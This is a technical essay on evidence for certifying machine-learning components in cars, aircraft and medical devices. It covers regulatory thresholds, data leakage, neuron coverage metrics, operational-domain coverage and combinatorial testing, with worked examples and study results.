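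Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have a risk management process and to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article gives a number. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, so the same company may choose the threshold, run the test and judge the result. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products generally goes through the product's existing procedure.

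Lawmakers expected technical standards to fill in the detail, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

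Taken together, the rules contain few numbers that an assessor could apply directly to a model:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Failure rate | Coverage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposals and ED-324 | Drafts | Limits for failures of the aircraft; no general figure for the model | Every statement of the surrounding program at Level C; no general percentage for the model |
| FAA issue papers | In use | Limits for failures of the aircraft; model requirements agreed by project | Agreed by project |
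| UL 4600, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Developer sets and justifies it | No general percentage |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | None for the model; the system must avoid specified collisions | Set scenarios, no percentage |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | In force | Indicative: one death per ten million hours | No general percentage |
| FDA device review | In use, with draft guidance on AI | Accuracy targets by device | Results by subgroup, no percentage |
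| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider sets thresholds | Representative data, no percentage |

### What records can establish

AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a widely used guide to organising this evidence. It divides the work into six stages: defining the learned component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage the developer produces records and uses them to support part of a safety case. If an assessor asks why the data contains no night images, for example, the developer should be able to point to a requirement that excludes night driving or admit a gap.

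The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* explains that the test data must be separate from the training data and cover enough of the operating conditions. Records can show who collected the test images, when the developers gained access to them and how often they used them. EASA would require strict separation for more critical components but might accept some shared data for less critical ones. If 10% of the test images came from the training set and the model got all of those right, a true error rate of 1% would be measured as 0.9%. This distortion is small, provided the developer knows about all the shared images.

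Labels need checking as well. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. If 1% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors on 1% of the images. Label errors that hide a model's mistakes are worse for safety. If the people labelling the images tend to overlook pedestrians behind parked cars, a model that learns to miss the same pedestrians will be scored as correct. An assessor can ask for two people to label the same images independently and examine where they disagree, though both may overlook the same pedestrian.

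Records also connect each result to a particular version of the model. Suppose a developer tests a braking network, retrains it with more night images and installs the new version. The earlier test results belong to a different network, even if the program around it hasn't changed. Agogino and colleagues therefore ask for performance evidence during development, after training, and after engineers convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft. Version records let an assessor check that the evidence from this last stage came from the model awaiting approval.

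Good training records do not prove that the training worked. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the resulting fixed model. Applicants have to qualify the training tools (show that they are dependable) only if they want certification credit for them. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools in general, saying that a tool may not need qualification if someone independently checks all its output.

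### How good test results can mislead

Data leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use helps a model during training or testing. Suppose a developer films 500 landings for 20 seconds each, at ten images a second, and randomly assigns 70% of the 100,000 images to training and 30% to testing. Although no image is in both sets, practically every landing has images in both. A test image may have been taken only a tenth of a second after a training image, so the model can do well by recognising the landing. To test the model on new landings, the developer has to keep all the images from each landing in the same set. To test it at new airports, the developer has to keep all the images from each airport in the same set.

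In *Effect of Data Leakage in Brain MRI Classification Using 2D Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) gave brain scans random labels, so there was nothing real to learn. The network still reached about 96% accuracy when slices of the same person's brain could appear in both training and test data. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when all of a person's slices were in the same set.

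A developer can avoid this mistake and still get misleading results from unrepresentative data. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

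The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had contributed no training data. The researchers found that a network could identify the source institution almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every one from the National Institutes of Health would have scored 0.861 without examining the lungs.

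Before any test, an assessor with good data records could have seen that the two institutions had very different rates of pneumonia, which was a warning sign. But the assessor could not have learned from the records that the score would drop to 0.815. That required testing on X-rays from a third institution. Only about 40 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

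## Coverage measured inside the network

A developer with good records and test results may still want to know what the tests have missed. Structural coverage of the code can't show this, because a neural network runs the same code for every input. Researchers instead measure the activity of the network's units.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the first such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the network's units, and it counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*,

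neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| ÷ |N|.

The formula printed in the paper has "for all x", but its text and experiments use "at least one".

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two layers of three neurons:

- A1 = 4x + y
- A2 = −2y
- A3 = −x + y
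- B1 = 2·A1 − 7·A2 + A3
- B2 = 3·A1 + 6·A2 − 5·A3
- B3 = −A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3

Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero before passing it on. With a threshold of 0, three tests give:

| Test (x, y) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Neurons covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| (1, −0.1) | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 0 | 6 of 6 (100%) |

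Two tests are enough for 100% coverage. The calculation doesn't use the network's final answer, so swapping the labels "brake" and "don't brake" on its outputs wouldn't change the coverage. Coverage also depends on the threshold. If it were 5, the same three tests would cover only B1, B2 and B3, or 50%.

Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran every line of a network's code but never covered more than 34% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.75. The figure was only 0.3% to 1.5% for three large image classifiers, so larger networks can look harder to cover. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage, but the comparison only shows that it is harder to satisfy. It isn't always very hard, since their test generator took nine images and under eight seconds to reach 100% on networks that read handwritten digits. That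 figure left out the last, fully connected layers, where some neurons were difficult to activate.

Counting neurons one at a time also misses combinations. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown's face for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are both highly active. A photograph of an ordinary face and another of a red car would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake.

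### Finer measures

Later measures set more demanding targets. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give formulas for several of them. For k-multisection coverage, the developer records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into *k* equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

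k-multisection coverage = sections reached ÷ (k × number of neurons).

Suppose every neuron in the small network ranged from 0 to 20 in training, and *k* is 4. The three tests then reach 9 of the 24 sections, or 38%. The developer has to test moderate outputs as well as high ones, but the number of sections grows quickly. An image classifier with 14,888 neurons has almost 149,000 sections when *k* is 10.

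Boundary coverage instead counts the neurons that tests push above or below their training range:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above + neurons pushed below) ÷ (2 × number of neurons).

The three tests score 0%. Inputs that raise this score are unlike anything in the training data, so they may reveal unexpected behaviour but may also lie outside the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Some targets are impossible to reach because a neuron that turns negative results into zero can never go below a training minimum of zero. If all the neurons are like this, the score cannot exceed 50%.

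Surprise adequacy compares the pattern of activity that a test produces with the patterns from the training data. One version estimates how unlikely the new pattern is. Another, as Yan and colleagues define it, is a ratio:

surprise = distance to the nearest training example with the same answer ÷ distance to the nearest one with a different answer.

If those distances are 2 and 8, the surprise is 0.25. If they are 6 and 3, the surprise is 2, which means the test resembles examples of some other class more than examples of the class the network chose. Each surprise score describes a single input. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* how to turn these scores into a coverage figure. The developer sets a lower and an upper limit, divides the range between them into buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test.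 To calculate this figure, an assessor needs the training data as well as the weights, and has to choose the layer, the limits and the number of buckets.

Sun and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), an aircraft-software criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Under their "sign-sign" criterion, two tests cover a pair of neurons if both neurons switch on or off between the tests while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays as it was. The tests (0, −1) and (1, −0.1) cover A1 with B1, and A1 with B3. No other two tests in the table switch only one neuron in the earlier layer, so the tests cover two of the nine pairs, or 22%. Three related criteria accept a large change in value instead of a switch, for the earlier neuron,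 the later one, or both.

Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage and also shows that neurons affect one another, but it takes much more work to achieve. The smallest network that Sun and colleagues tested had 152 hidden neurons but 2,860 neuron pairs between its hidden layers. They used an optimisation program to find suitable tests for small and medium networks, and a faster search that may miss some tests for large ones.

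The same three tests therefore score 100%, 38%, 0% or 22%, depending on the measure. The figures are easy to produce. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six such measures, with trials on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomy.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most researchers who studied this question used adversarial examples as the faults. These are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's output. They are convenient because a program can generate thousands and nobody has to label them. But they are a poor substitute for dangerous failures, since a camera used for automatic braking will encounter low sun far more often than carefully altered pixels.

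Sun and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and generated tests to cover as many pairs of neurons as possible. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs revealed an adversarial example. The team took this as evidence that the criterion was useful. But their program also looked for the smallest change to each image that would meet the coverage target, and searches for adversarial examples look for small changes too.

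In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues made a similar objection to earlier results. Fine-grained criteria divide a network's possible activity into a huge number of small regions. In a preliminary study, the researchers found adversarial examples throughout these regions, whereas natural images were very sparse. If so, a program that looks for adversarial examples will find them almost anywhere, and its success is little evidence about coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title, where robustness means resistance to adversarial alterations.

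Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, raised coverage deliberately. They took two standard programs for making adversarial examples and added a reward for spreading activity more evenly across a layer. They ran these on eight networks: four that read digits, two that classify small photographs and two that steer a car. The result was 2,095 sets of tests containing over 200,000 images. For each of three qualities they obtained 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

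| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looking natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Producing a balanced range of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Some answers involve more active neurons than others, so altering images to raise coverage made the model give those answers more often. Another way of raising coverage might do less damage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, but they do not call the measure useless.

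Yan and colleagues examined training instead. They took eight networks for three sets of images and added ten batches of 250 adversarial images to the training data, each time choosing the images that raised coverage most. They retrained the networks on each enlarged set. Coverage rose, but robustness did not rise steadily. The correlations between the coverage measures and eleven measures of robustness lay between about −0.4 and 0.4, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, the original training data had already reached 100% neuron coverage, so adding images could not raise it. The experiment weakens the analogy with ordinary software, in which developers find uncovered code, test it and fix what they find, but it doesn't directly show how useful coverage of a test set is.

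Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated and extended this work with nine networks and four image datasets in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Retraining on examples that increased coverage gave no statistically significant advantage over retraining on examples that did not. Gradient methods also found more failures than coverage-driven test generators, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. These methods use the network's weights to calculate which small changes to an image will push the network towards a wrong answer.

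### A newer measure without thresholds

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called Neural Coverage that avoids arbitrary thresholds. It is based on how much the neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together, across the tests. Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't work as a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

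Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by counting a test only if it raises the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found that the score varied by up to 10.4%. The network's last layer also contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the score gave almost no information about the other layers.

An assessor could handle the problem of order by fixing it in advance. The lack of an upper limit is harder to handle, because there is no score at which testing is complete. Older measures have a fixed list of targets and can reach 100%, but someone has to choose the thresholds or sections that define the list.

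### Searching for failures

Besides scoring a finished set of tests, coverage can guide a program as it generates new ones, as Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a review of 89 papers. The program starts with some ordinary images, alters one by rotating, blurring or darkening it, and runs the network on the result. If the altered image increases coverage, the program keeps it as a starting point for further changes. It also records any failures. This process is meant to find unusual behaviour rather than many variations on one mistake. Guo and colleagues list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

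Pei and colleagues had some evidence that neuron coverage helps find more varied failures. In three experiments on handwritten digits, they searched for altered images on which similar networks disagreed, with and without neuron coverage as an extra goal. Adding that goal reduced the number of such images by 10% to 14%, for example from 871 to 776, but increased their diversity, which Pei and colleagues measured as the distance between each altered image and its original. Larger alterations do not necessarily produce more varied failures, and very large ones may produce images that no camera would take.

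The retraining experiments provide better support. Yan and colleagues found that training a network on gradient-based examples did not protect it against the failures that coverage-driven programs found, and that training on those failures did not protect it against gradient-based examples. Yang and colleagues confirmed that gradient-based retraining did not repair the failures found by coverage-driven programs. A developer who uses only the more productive method would therefore miss some failures. But showing that coverage guidance is responsible for finding them requires a comparison with a program that makes the same alterations without it.

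Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, made such a comparison for networks that turn camera images into electrical pulses for implants in the retina or the brain. Engineers can write safety limits directly for these outputs, such as keeping the retinal implant's total current below 6 milliamps. The team compared five internal coverage measures, six measures based on inputs, outputs or limit violations, and four simple strategies that used no coverage. Each method ran for the same amount of time.

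Two output-based measures did best when the team gave equal weight to the number and variety of violations. One rewarded tests that brought an output to a new level relative to its safety limit, and the other rewarded new ranges of output values. A simple strategy that kept altering the worst image found a very large number of violations, but nearly all were alike. Downing and colleagues had tuned their own measures in pilot runs but took the settings for the internal ones from earlier work, which may have widened the gap between the two. Still, it makes sense that a search for unsafe outputs works better when outputs guide it. An outside assessor can also use output-based measures when the developer withholds the weights.

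The method is harder to apply to a camera-based braking system. The output "no vehicle ahead" does not violate a limit by itself, so someone has to know whether a vehicle was there. A developer can build that knowledge into a simulated scene or label real images, and might then use how late the car brakes to guide the search.

### What an assessor can do with the results

If a coverage-guided search finds that the camera system misses a stopped lorry in heavy spray, the developer has a failure to investigate, whatever the coverage. A final coverage score of 98% is much harder to use. In ordinary software, engineers have to explain any code that the tests did not run, but there is often no explanation for the uncovered 2% of a network's neurons. Those neurons may respond to lorries at dusk or only to inputs that the camera will never produce.

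A search that finds no failures is informative only if it would probably have found any that existed. Kim and colleagues recommend checking this with planted faults. They used 101 faulty versions of a network that classifies small photographs, with faults that imitate common developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed only 44 of them. A set of slightly altered images exposed 46, even though none of the alterations had changed the original network's answers. Real faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, so an assessor would want to know how the developer chose the planted faults.

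## Coverage of operating conditions

An assessor can check which operating conditions the developer has tested without seeing the model's weights. Conditions such as rain and speed mean the same thing for every model. The developer divides the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions and counts those that contain a test. EASA's proposals call for this kind of completeness but do not specify how to measure it.

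### Counting the conditions

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a counting procedure for aviation. The procedure works equally well for a hypothetical car camera.

The developer first chooses parameters, here speed, rain and road surface, and merges any that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain. The developer then looks for dependencies between the parameters and removes impossible combinations, such as rain on a dry road. Other dependencies make a combination unlikely rather than impossible. Fog, for example, is less common in the afternoon. Stefani and colleagues would let a developer leave out unlikely combinations only if the authority agrees.

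The developer then divides each range into bins, making them narrower where small changes matter more for safety. Suppose there are four bins for speed, three for rain (none, light, moderate) and two for the road surface (dry, wet). They form 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells. Eight cells combine rain with a dry road, which leaves 16 admissible ones. A cell counts as covered if at least one test falls inside it:

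domain coverage = admissible cells with at least one test ÷ all admissible cells.

If the tests reached 12 cells, domain coverage is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. The developer lists the four untested cells, runs a test in each and recalculates the coverage. If the impossible cells had been counted too, the same tests would have covered 50% of the domain, and further testing could not have raised coverage above 67%.

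### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Five variables describe each situation:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
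| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |
| Number of cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The drop from 55 million cells to 192,000 comes entirely from giving two variables a single bin each. One is the intruder's vertical rate, which never varied because the intruder always flew level in the simulations. The other is the previous advisory, which the team left out because it keeps the advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. A developer could therefore cover all 192,000 cells without testing a climbing intruder, even though the stated range includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute.

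The team then removed cells it considered impossible or harmless. One rule excludes aircraft that are too far apart vertically to meet in time. With six seconds left, the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 320 feet. The team counts anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so it left out intruders more than 420 feet above or below. Another rule excludes encounters between aircraft already moving apart vertically. Together the rules removed 60.2% of the cells, leaving 76,416. These figures are consistent with the altitude rule removing about a fifth of the cells and the moving-apart rule removing half of the rest.

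The moving-apart rule discards some safety-relevant combinations, though Stefani and colleagues argue otherwise. An aircraft that is 30 feet below the intruder and descending at 120 feet per minute will be only 40 feet below it five seconds later, well within the 100-foot limit. A faulty network might also issue a climb instruction to a pilot who is safely descending away from the intruder, and tests confined to the remaining combinations would not reveal that fault.

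The simulations had produced 1.97 million recorded states, ten times the number of cells in the adjusted grid. Yet these states fell into only 6,455 cells, an average of about 305 per cell, and the two rules removed more than two-thirds of those cells. The same data therefore give three different coverage figures:

| Cells that count | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | At most 58,095 | At most 0.11% |
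| Two variables reduced to one bin | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Impossible and "harmless" cells also removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The top row is a calculation from the published figures that assumes the most favourable case, in which every covered cell included all nine previous advisories. Wider bins would also change the result. With 10 altitude bins instead of 100, the same tests could have given coverage of up to 33.6% instead of 3.36%.

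Low coverage is unsurprising because nobody designed these simulations to cover the ODD. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells, from which the team can derive altitudes, vertical rates and times for new simulations. An assessor also needs the table of bins and the reason for each removal, because the coverage percentage depends on both.

### Testing pairs and triples

Ten conditions with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, far too many to try on a road. Combinatorial testing sets a smaller target, such as including every pair of values, or every triple, in at least one test. For *k* conditions with *v* values each, the number of combinations of *t* values is

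C(*k*, *t*) × *v*ᵗ,

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* conditions out of *k*. There are 45 ways to choose two conditions out of ten, with 25 pairs of values for each, which makes 1,125 pairs. For three conditions the count is 120 × 125 = 15,000 triples.

Each test sets a value for all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 25 tests, and covering every triple at least 125. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that real test sets may need to be two or three times these minimums, because tests inevitably overlap. A set of 75 tests might then cover 100% of the pairs, but at most 60% of the triples and less than 0.001% of the full combinations.

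The argument for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from records of past failures. Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger 93% of the failures. In earlier studies they reviewed, testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls with sufficiently detailed records. None of the failures in these studies needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes testing all four- to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", while noting that it may not find every defect.

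These records include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and people are less likely to notice a failure that needs ten conditions at once. Results also varied between programs. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, tests of all pairs detected over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to variables with few possible values and to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events, and a car's camera system meets neither condition.

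### Do small combinations suffice for learned models?

In ordinary software, a few conditions usually explain a failure because programmers write rules such as NIST's example, "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", and a mistake in that rule shows up whenever both conditions hold. A neural network has no such rules to inspect, so separate evidence is needed to show that a few conditions usually explain its failures too.

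*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about photographs. It used 1,500 questions and altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording of each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 400 combinations per question. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" after either a slight blur to the photograph or a change to a few letters in the question, but "brown" after both.

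The two Qwen models failed under at least one combination of alterations on 26% to 29% of the questions they had passed under every separate alteration. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests on these questions, so an average would have hidden the problem. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of conditions found only 53% to 57% of the questions on which some combination caused a failure.

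How strong this evidence against testing pairs is depends on how conditions are defined. Wan and Wang treated the type of image alteration, its strength, the type of text alteration and its strength as four conditions, and 25 tests can cover every pair of these. If "image alteration" and "text alteration" were instead treated as two conditions with 20 values each, every failure would involve just two conditions, but covering all the pairs would take 400 tests. A developer using the first definition could therefore claim full pair coverage after only 25 tests.

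The choice of tests mattered too. With the same limit of 25 tests, starting with the strongest alterations found 65% to 68% of the vulnerable questions, and ordering them based on other models' failures found about 80%.

Average accuracy is easier to predict. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) applied one or two alterations at a time in five image and language tasks, then trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four. Its error was below 7% when averaged over groups of tests, but reached about 11 percentage points in one group where all three alterations were severe. This is compatible with Wan and Wang's result, because accuracy can decline predictably even when it is hard to tell which inputs will fail. However, an error of several percentage points is far too large for checking a limit of one failure in ten million hours.

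Combinatorial counts can also show which combinations are new to a model. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) focuses on differences between data sets. A developer can use this idea to list combinations that occur in the test data but not in the training data, and examine the model's results on them separately.

### Scenarios for automated driving

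Developers often test automated cars in scenarios, short sequences of events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that the PEGASUS project developed a systematic version of this approach because testing by distance driven is impractical. Developers can also divide each scenario into bins by its parameters.

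In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026) ran over 1,000 simulations and varied five parameters: the car's speed (divided into 7 bins), the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist (5 bins), the angle of approach (8), the starting distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). Every bin had at least one test, so they reported 100% coverage of the parameter space.

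That figure is the average of five separate counts, and nine well-chosen simulations could have achieved it. The full grid has 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 cells, and 1,000 simulations could cover at most 6.6% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is more informative if their list of critical combinations is sound.

*WM-Cov* (2026) also counts pairs, and combines their coverage with that of single categories in one weighted score. If a test set covers every category but only 40% of the pairs, the score is 70% with equal weights and 94% with a weight of 0.9 on single categories. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering all pairs or triples of the most influential conditions and adding tests at the edges of their ranges. An assessor can interpret a separate figure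 for pairs or triples more easily than a weighted score.

### Adding how often conditions occur

Domain coverage gives the same weight to a cell that the system enters every day as to one that it enters once in ten years. This helps developers find gaps, but a test set spread evenly over the cells does not reflect how often each one occurs in operation, so the average accuracy measured on it can be misleading.

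*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the proportions measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7%.

Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the operational design domain (ODD) and demonstrates this for driverless trains. Engineers list what a train may encounter, such as types of track, signals, weather and other vehicles, and divide their properties into classes. They estimate how often each class occurs and describe dependencies between classes, for example that high-speed lines have no tight curves. A program then calculates the probability of each combination, so engineers don't have to enter every one by hand. Testers can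 draw new cases in these proportions or reweight existing results to match them, but reweighting cannot supply results for untested classes.

The probabilities have to come from somewhere. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, prefer real-world data, followed by simulations, physical assumptions and finally expert judgement or existing standards. One of their measures for comparing the expected shares with those in the test data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

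*D* = the sum of *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *Q*) over all bins,

where *P* is a bin's expected share and *Q* its share in the test data. If the shares match exactly, *D* is 0. The team suggests treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. Suppose a developer expects 90% dry weather, 8% light rain and 2% heavy rain. A test set with a third of each would be convenient for covering cells, but it scores 0.72 and fails.

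A test set can also score well despite a dangerous gap. If fog makes up 0.1% of driving and the test set contains none, *D* can be as low as 0.006, because the method replaces the zero share with one in a million. The team also compares each parameter separately, so a test set could contain the right amounts of rain and darkness without containing any rain at night. The team's procedure therefore includes a separate check for missing combinations.

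### What the figure can hide

Leaving a condition off the list can raise the coverage figure. Suppose a developer has tested a braking camera in all 1,000 cells of its ODD, but always with the sun high. If someone adds the sun's height as a parameter with two values, high and low, there are 2,000 cells and coverage falls to 50%, although neither the camera nor the tests have changed. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, cite a car whose sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the rain, the shifting angle of the car and the direction of the sun. A list that included rain but not the direction of the sun would not have contained that combination.

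Recorded driving can reveal some gaps in a catalogue of scenario types. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, collected over 200,000 scenarios from one set of driving data. According to *What Did I Learn?* (2025), one of their measures is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and another is the share of the driving data that fits the catalogue. If 2% of the driving fits no scenario type, the developer can examine that 2% and extend the catalogue. This finds only events that were recorded, and de Gelder and colleagues leave the completeness of the recordings to future research.

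A listed condition may also vary too much within its bin. One test can represent a whole cell only if the model is about equally likely to fail anywhere in it, an assumption Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis. Developers have a lot of freedom in setting the boundaries between bins. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), guidelines such as ISO/PAS 8800 leave these boundaries to industry-specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement.

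Testing the most severe conditions can still miss failures. In Wan and Wang's experiment, 11% to 14% of the Qwen questions that passed all the separate alterations and the 25 strongest combinations failed under another combination. A developer can check a bin by running several tests inside it. If some pass and others fail, the bin may be too wide, or the list may lack a parameter that explains the difference.

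Coverage is harder to show for images. The five numbers in the VerticalCAS table describe the system's whole input, whereas "light rain, 80 km/h, daylight" leaves most of a camera image unspecified. Dola and colleagues use a generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers, and test combinations of those numbers. Their tests were more varied than those from existing methods. But the numbers often have no simple meaning like "rain" or "speed", so an assessor may be unable to relate them to the ODD. The generative model may also be unable to produce conditions missing from its training data.

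When tests are simulated, a covered cell may not resemble the real condition. Arif and colleagues show that combined alterations can make an image unidentifiable, and a model's failure on such an image is little evidence of how it would perform in real use. *WM-Cov* therefore includes a category for whether a simulated outcome is valid test evidence.

The simulation program may also contain mistakes. Chandra Shekar and Arab used a language model to turn written scenarios into simulation code. They evaluated 200 scenarios and reported 91.5% agreement between the code and the intended scenario. If about one scenario in twelve differs from its description, a developer who counts coverage from the descriptions may mark cells as covered that no test entered. Counting coverage from the speeds, distances and weather recorded during each run is safer, as is reporting simulated and real-world coverage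 separately.

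## How to read a coverage percentage

When the developer of a braking camera reports "98% coverage", an assessor needs the answers to five questions before the number means anything:

1. What did the developer count? It might be units inside the network, or combinations of speed, rain, road surface and light.
2. Out of what total? It might be 1,000 combinations, left over after the developer removed 400 as impossible.
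3. With what weights? Every combination may count equally, or each may count in proportion to how often cars meet it.
4. How many tests did each item get? Often the answer is one.
5. What counted as a pass? The car may have had to stop in time, or the test may only have had to run.

### Different quantities with the same name

Engineers and statisticians use "coverage" for several unrelated quantities, and 95% means something different for each:

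| Kind of coverage | Example | What "95%" means |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Tests exercise the units of a braking network | The tests activated 95% of the units |
| Domain | Tests sample combinations of speed, rain and light | At least one test took place in 95% of the listed combinations |
| Exposure-weighted domain | The same tests, weighted by driving time | The tested combinations make up 95% of driving |
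| Conformal prediction | A model lists the possible diagnoses for a skin lesion | The list contains the right diagnosis 95% of the time, on average |
| Selective prediction | A model passes uncertain scans to a doctor | The model answers 95% of scans and passes on 5% |
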